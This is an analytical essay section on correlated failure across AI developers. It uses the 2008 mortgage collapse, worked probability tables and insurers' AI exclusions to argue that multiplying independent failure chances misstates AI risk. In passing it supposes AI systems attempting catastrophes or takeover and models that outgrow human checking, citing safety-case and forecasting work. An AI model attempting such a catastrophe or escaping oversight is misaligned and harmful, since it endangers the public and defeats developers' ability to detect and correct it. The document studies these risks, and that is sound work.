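The mortgage collapse suggests an argument against any estimate of AI risk that treats developers as separate:

1. The estimate multiplies separate chances of failure, one for each developer or safeguard.
2. Developers share causes of failure.
3. The shared causes have their strongest effect in extreme conditions.
4. A calm record can't reveal this.
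5. The estimate is therefore misleading.

Nobody seems to have made this whole argument about AI developers. Several writers each make part of it, usually about something else, and this section combines those parts.

### Who makes which part

Dung and Mai show how much correlation can change an estimate, using safety techniques instead of companies. Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defense in depth, or using several protections so that some can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose a company uses ten techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and disaster strikes only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a one in 10 billion chance of disaster. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10 percent.

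Much weaker dependence would also invalidate the lower figure, which assumes independence. If there is a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats every technique, the chance of disaster is at least 1 percent, or 100 million times that figure.

Multiplying probabilities doesn't require independence if each one after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of several premises this way and estimates about a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Varying the inputs from low to high moved the estimate between about 1 and 40 percent. Drawing them at random gave a slightly narrower range, but the author admits that this misses some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about one premise is probably too optimistic about others.

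Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that financial firms might make similar decisions because they all get the same signal from one base model or data supplier. He added that the existing rules for checking models mainly address risks to a single firm. Every firm could pass such a check while relying on the same flawed model.

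Gensler had made the link to 2008 earlier, in a paper with Lily Bailey. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* summarizes their argument that models built on the same data will probably make highly correlated predictions, and reports that they compared this danger to the reliance on three rating agencies for CDOs. But they were writing about banks and funds that use AI, so their argument implies that one developer's customers could fail together, not that several developers could.

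The economist Jon Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "wrong-way risk" in finance, in which people come to trust AI because it works well in normal times, although it is least reliable in rare, extreme ones. It is less reliable then because, as Danielsson (2025) explains in *AI and financial stability*, financial crises come only about once in 43 years, so nearly all the available data describe ordinary conditions.

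Future Nexus' *The Real AI Risk Isn't Superintelligence. It's Sameness* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It compares the mortgage models of 2008 with the AI models that many institutions now share, and warns that correlated failure is usually invisible in good times. But it too is about institutions that use AI, not the chance that a developer causes a disaster.

The argument doesn't need all of its premises. If developers share any important cause of failure, multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the wrong answer, whether or not the cause has a stronger effect in extreme conditions. This matters because there is hardly any evidence about AI failures in extreme conditions. The argument doesn't need a calm record either, since that only explains why nobody would notice the mistake. The argument doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

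### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in some period. In one version, their failures are independent. In the other, each developer has a 2 percent chance of failure when conditions are good, which is 90 percent of the time, and a 32 percent chance when conditions are bad. These figures come from the example of ten loans and are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

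| Developers that fail | Independent | Good and bad conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 40.1% | 26.3% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Four or more | 0.1% | 4.05% |
| All ten | one in 10 trillion | one in 890,000 |

As with the loans, the average number of failures is the same in both versions, but shared causes leave more periods with none.

Any shared cause of this kind lowers the chance of at least one failure, as long as each developer's overall chance of failing stays at 5 percent. If all ten developers fail at the same rate r in given conditions, the chance that none fails is (1 − r)¹⁰. Plotted against r, this chance curves upward, so when r varies between conditions, the average chance of no failures is higher than it would be if r were always 5 percent.

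### When one failure is enough

The junior claim on a pool loses money as soon as one bond defaults. Humanity would be like the junior investor if a single developer's AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Assuming independence would then overstate the risk, giving an estimate of 40 percent instead of 26. Similarity among developers would even reduce the risk, because ten companies with the same weakness offer fewer separate ways for something to go wrong than ten companies with different ones.

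*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which raises the chance that developing it will end in catastrophe. This is correct if any one of the risks would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the overall chance is higher if they are independent than if they tend to occur together. But the paper's main point is that solving one risk, such as misaligned AI, would leave the others in place, which can be true even if the risks are correlated.

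The owner of a senior claim loses money only if several bonds default together. Society would be in a similar position if it could survive a few AI failures while other developers' systems kept working. For instance, a government might use one company's AI to find and contain a rogue system built by another, or a hospital might switch to a different supplier. If society can cope with three failures but not four, the chance of disaster is 4 percent, about 39 times the estimate that assumes failures are independent.

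The warning from the mortgage collapse therefore applies when safety depends on other developers not failing, and it is most serious when safety depends on most of them not failing. If just two failures were enough for disaster, assuming independence would put the risk at 8.6 percent instead of 10.2 percent, which is a small error by the standards of AI forecasting.

Both positions may be realistic for different kinds of failure. Other organizations coped with the AI break-ins of summer 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says none of the break-ins did substantial real-world harm. But a failure by a much more capable system might leave nobody able to respond.

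Assuming independence overstates the risk of at least one failure only if the 5 percent figure is right. An analyst who overlooked the bad conditions would give each developer a 2 percent chance of failure. The estimate would be 18 percent for at least one failure and 0.003 percent for four or more, and both figures would be too low. This is closer to what happened with mortgages, where missing one shock made both the default probabilities and the correlations wrong.

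Dependence also changes how much each additional developer adds to the risk. Going from 10 developers to 20 raises the chance of at least one failure by 24 percentage points if failures are independent, but by only 14 if developers share good or bad conditions. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, a forecaster who assumes independence will therefore overestimate how much safer the world would be with fewer developers.

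### Where developers differ from mortgages

A mortgage pool contains thousands of loans, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so individual luck has more effect on the share of AI developers that fail. If the correlation is 0.17, shared causes account for about 67 percent of the variance in the number of failures among ten developers, compared with over 99 percent among 1,000 loans.

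But multiplying the developers' individual failure probabilities isn't safe even when the group is small. With just three developers, the same good and bad conditions make all three 26 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. A small group does have a practical advantage, because an analyst can examine every developer's training methods, safety tests and suppliers, whereas nobody could examine every loan under a mortgage CDO.

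There is also no record of catastrophic AI failures from which to estimate how correlated they are. Moody's could at least have studied decades of defaults on home loans, but any figure for AI is a judgment. The lack of data is as good a reason to distrust a correlation of zero as it is to distrust a precise high one.

A lack of catastrophes may still be evidence about shared causes of failure. Suppose the bad conditions are a permanent flaw in a method that every developer uses, and an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw exists. With the failure rates above, one period in which none of the ten developers fails lowers that chance to 0.3 percent. A record without failures can therefore be strong evidence against a danger that would already be present. It isn't evidence against a danger that depends on something new, such as models becoming too capable for people to check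 their work. The claim that such a record can't be evidence about shared causes is too broad, although it holds for the cases that worry people most.

AI failures may also spread from one system to another. Foreclosures spread between neighbors too, but AI agents could spread failures much faster and over any distance. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, and each such failure has a 10 percent chance of causing a failure at each of the others, with no further spread. The chance of at least one failure is still 40 percent, because a failure has to occur before it can spread. The chance of four or more rises from 0.1 to about 6 percent, and each developer's chance of failure rises from 5 to 9.2 percent. The possibility of spread therefore strengthens the warning from the mortgage collapse where safety relies on other developers, but assuming independence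 no longer overstates the chance of at least one failure.

The most hopeful difference is that developers can react to a warning. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a group of AI systems, any of which could attempt a catastrophe on its own. If n systems each had an independent chance p of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The paper rejects this formula partly because developers may see an attempt fail and guard against the next one. In its deliberately extreme example, a developer that sees a clear and competent attempt withdraws all its AI systems until it has justified their safety again.

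A first failure is a more useful warning when developers' failures are dependent. If developers share conditions that may be good or bad, a first failure raises the estimated chance of failure at any other developer from 5 to 21 percent, so the others have a strong reason to look for the same flaw. If failures were independent, the estimate would stay at 5 percent.

Suppose any failures among the ten developers happen one at a time, and the first leads all the others to fix whatever made conditions bad, cutting each one's chance of failure to 2 percent. The chance of four or more failures falls from 4.05 percent to 0.006 percent, lower than under independence. The chance of at least one failure stays at 26 percent, because the first developer to fail gets no warning. But if there is an even chance that the warning comes too late, the chance of four or more failures rises back to about 2 percent.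 Whether developers can react matters more to the senior position than a modest error in the correlation does. Their ability to react depends on the first failure being visible and survivable, and on competitors being willing to stop and investigate.

### Estimating without a known correlation

An analyst who knows only that each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given period can still conclude that the chance of at least one failure is between 5 and 50 percent. It is 5 percent if all ten always fail together, and 50 percent if no two ever fail in the same period, because their chances then add up.

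The average number of failures per period is 0.5, so the chance of four or more failures in a period must be between zero and 12.5 percent. The chance is highest if every failure comes in a group of exactly four, because there would then be a group in 0.5/4 of periods.

These limits are wide, but they hold whether or not the failures are related. An analyst who is confident that one developer's failure never makes the others' failures less likely can lower the upper limit on the probability of at least one failure from 50 percent to 40 percent, the figure for independent failures.

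A forecaster can also try a range of correlations. The next table uses the same correlation formula as for loans, but the shared failure rate follows a beta distribution instead of taking one of two values.

| Correlation between failures | At least one of ten fails | Four or more fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 34.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.17 | 25.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
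| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes four or more failures nine times as likely as under independence. It matters more to a forecaster that an error in the correlation can change the chance of four or more failures by a factor of more than 50, but changes the chance of at least one by a factor of eight at most.

As with loans, the chance of many failures together depends on the pattern of correlation as well as its strength. At the same correlation of 0.17, the chance of four or more failures is 3.2 percent in this table, 4.05 percent with good and bad conditions, and about 1 percent if bad conditions are much rarer but almost every developer fails in them.

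Another approach is to name a stressful scenario, as S&P's loan analysts did with the Great Depression, and ask how many developers would fail in it. Suppose each developer normally has a 2 percent chance of failure, but a 60 percent chance if models become too capable for people to check their work. If that scenario has a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of four or more failures is 0.95 percent. If it has a 10 percent chance, the chance of four or more failures rises to 9.5 percent, while the chance of at least one rises only from 19 to 26 percent.

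Almost all of the risk of joint failure now depends on how likely the scenario is and how developers would fare in it. These questions are easier to debate than a correlation coefficient, which few people have any intuition for. But an analyst can only include scenarios that someone has thought of. S&P chose a severe scenario for loans and still missed what would happen to the CDOs.

### Scenario models of AI risk

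*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the chance of catastrophe under different ways of governing AI development. Its model starts from the chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed, which it sets at either 75 or 25 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent figure is an estimate by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

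| Regime | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers race | 75% | 25% |
| Developers must justify the safety of their systems | 40% | 10% |
| Developers follow a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

The figures in the first two rows are assumptions, and the last row is calculated from them. Under a common rule, the result barely depends on which starting value is right. But the estimated benefit of coordination is 69 percentage points with the higher value and only 21 with the lower one, so we can't use the model to determine how much coordination would help without first determining how dangerous racing is. Surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10 percent, suggest that even the lower value may be too high, although the survey questions weren't specifically about development at full speed.

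The problem of dividing blame, which came up with mortgages, also arises in the paper. With a starting point of 25 percent, removing the contest between developers closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and coordination if that change is made first, but 44 percent on average across the two possible orders.

An estimate that treats the hazard as shared doesn't require guessing a correlation between developers. It also doesn't distinguish a disaster caused by one developer from one that needed several to fail.

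*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models dependence explicitly, but for a business that uses AI. Its example is a delivery company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each of these three stages gets its own distribution of delays or losses, and a copula or a similar method joins the distributions. Simulating the whole process many times, with and without AI, then shows how the chance of a very large loss changes.

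When no data on AI failures exist, Perrier borrows a "lookalike" distribution from something similar, such as older warehouse machinery, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. The company updates these figures as it collects its own data.

This method is much better than treating the stages as independent, and it makes every assumption visible. But experts have to choose how likely and how severe the extreme failures are, as Moody's specialists chose its first correlations. New data will mostly improve the estimates for ordinary days. An analyst who applied the method to AI developers would also have to find something that resembles a catastrophe at an AI company, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

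### Insurers and losses that arrive together

Insurers face the same problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million on average and almost never more than $25 million. If all the clients use the same AI model, and claims can arise only from a flaw that affects every client at once, the average is still $10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer will have to pay $1 billion.

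Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. The insurer W. R. Berkley had proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients at once, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

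*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the standard exclusions that followed: three template clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The main one took effect in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, CSIS reports, and more than 60 insurers filed such requests during the year. One of them was AIG, which had lost heavily on mortgage CDOs but says it has no current plans to use its AI exclusion.

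Some insurers sell cover for AI, but specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy only about $300 million of cover.

CSIS argues that when a thousand small clients share a model, their insurer in effect has one large client. It compares the problem to terrorism and nuclear accidents, where private insurers would not cover the worst losses until governments agreed to take part of the risk. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI, but notes that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses.

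The exclusions are only partial evidence that insurers fear correlation. Insurers have little data on AI losses, can't see how their clients use AI, and face a rapid increase in lawsuits. Any of these would be a reason to withdraw even if every claim were independent. Chubb's exclusion is the clearest evidence, because Chubb still covers individual failures and excludes only clustered ones. Insurers also have a better incentive to estimate risk accurately than the rating agencies had, since they lose money when their estimates are wrong.

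However, they are concerned with failures that affect many customers of one developer, not with failures at many developers. An insurer could reduce the danger by covering clients who use different companies' models, but only to the extent that those models don't fail together.

Insurers may also still hold much of the risk they are trying to avoid. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, cited by CSIS, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI or charge for covering it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the lack of explicit terms could lead to disputes over claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October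 that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".
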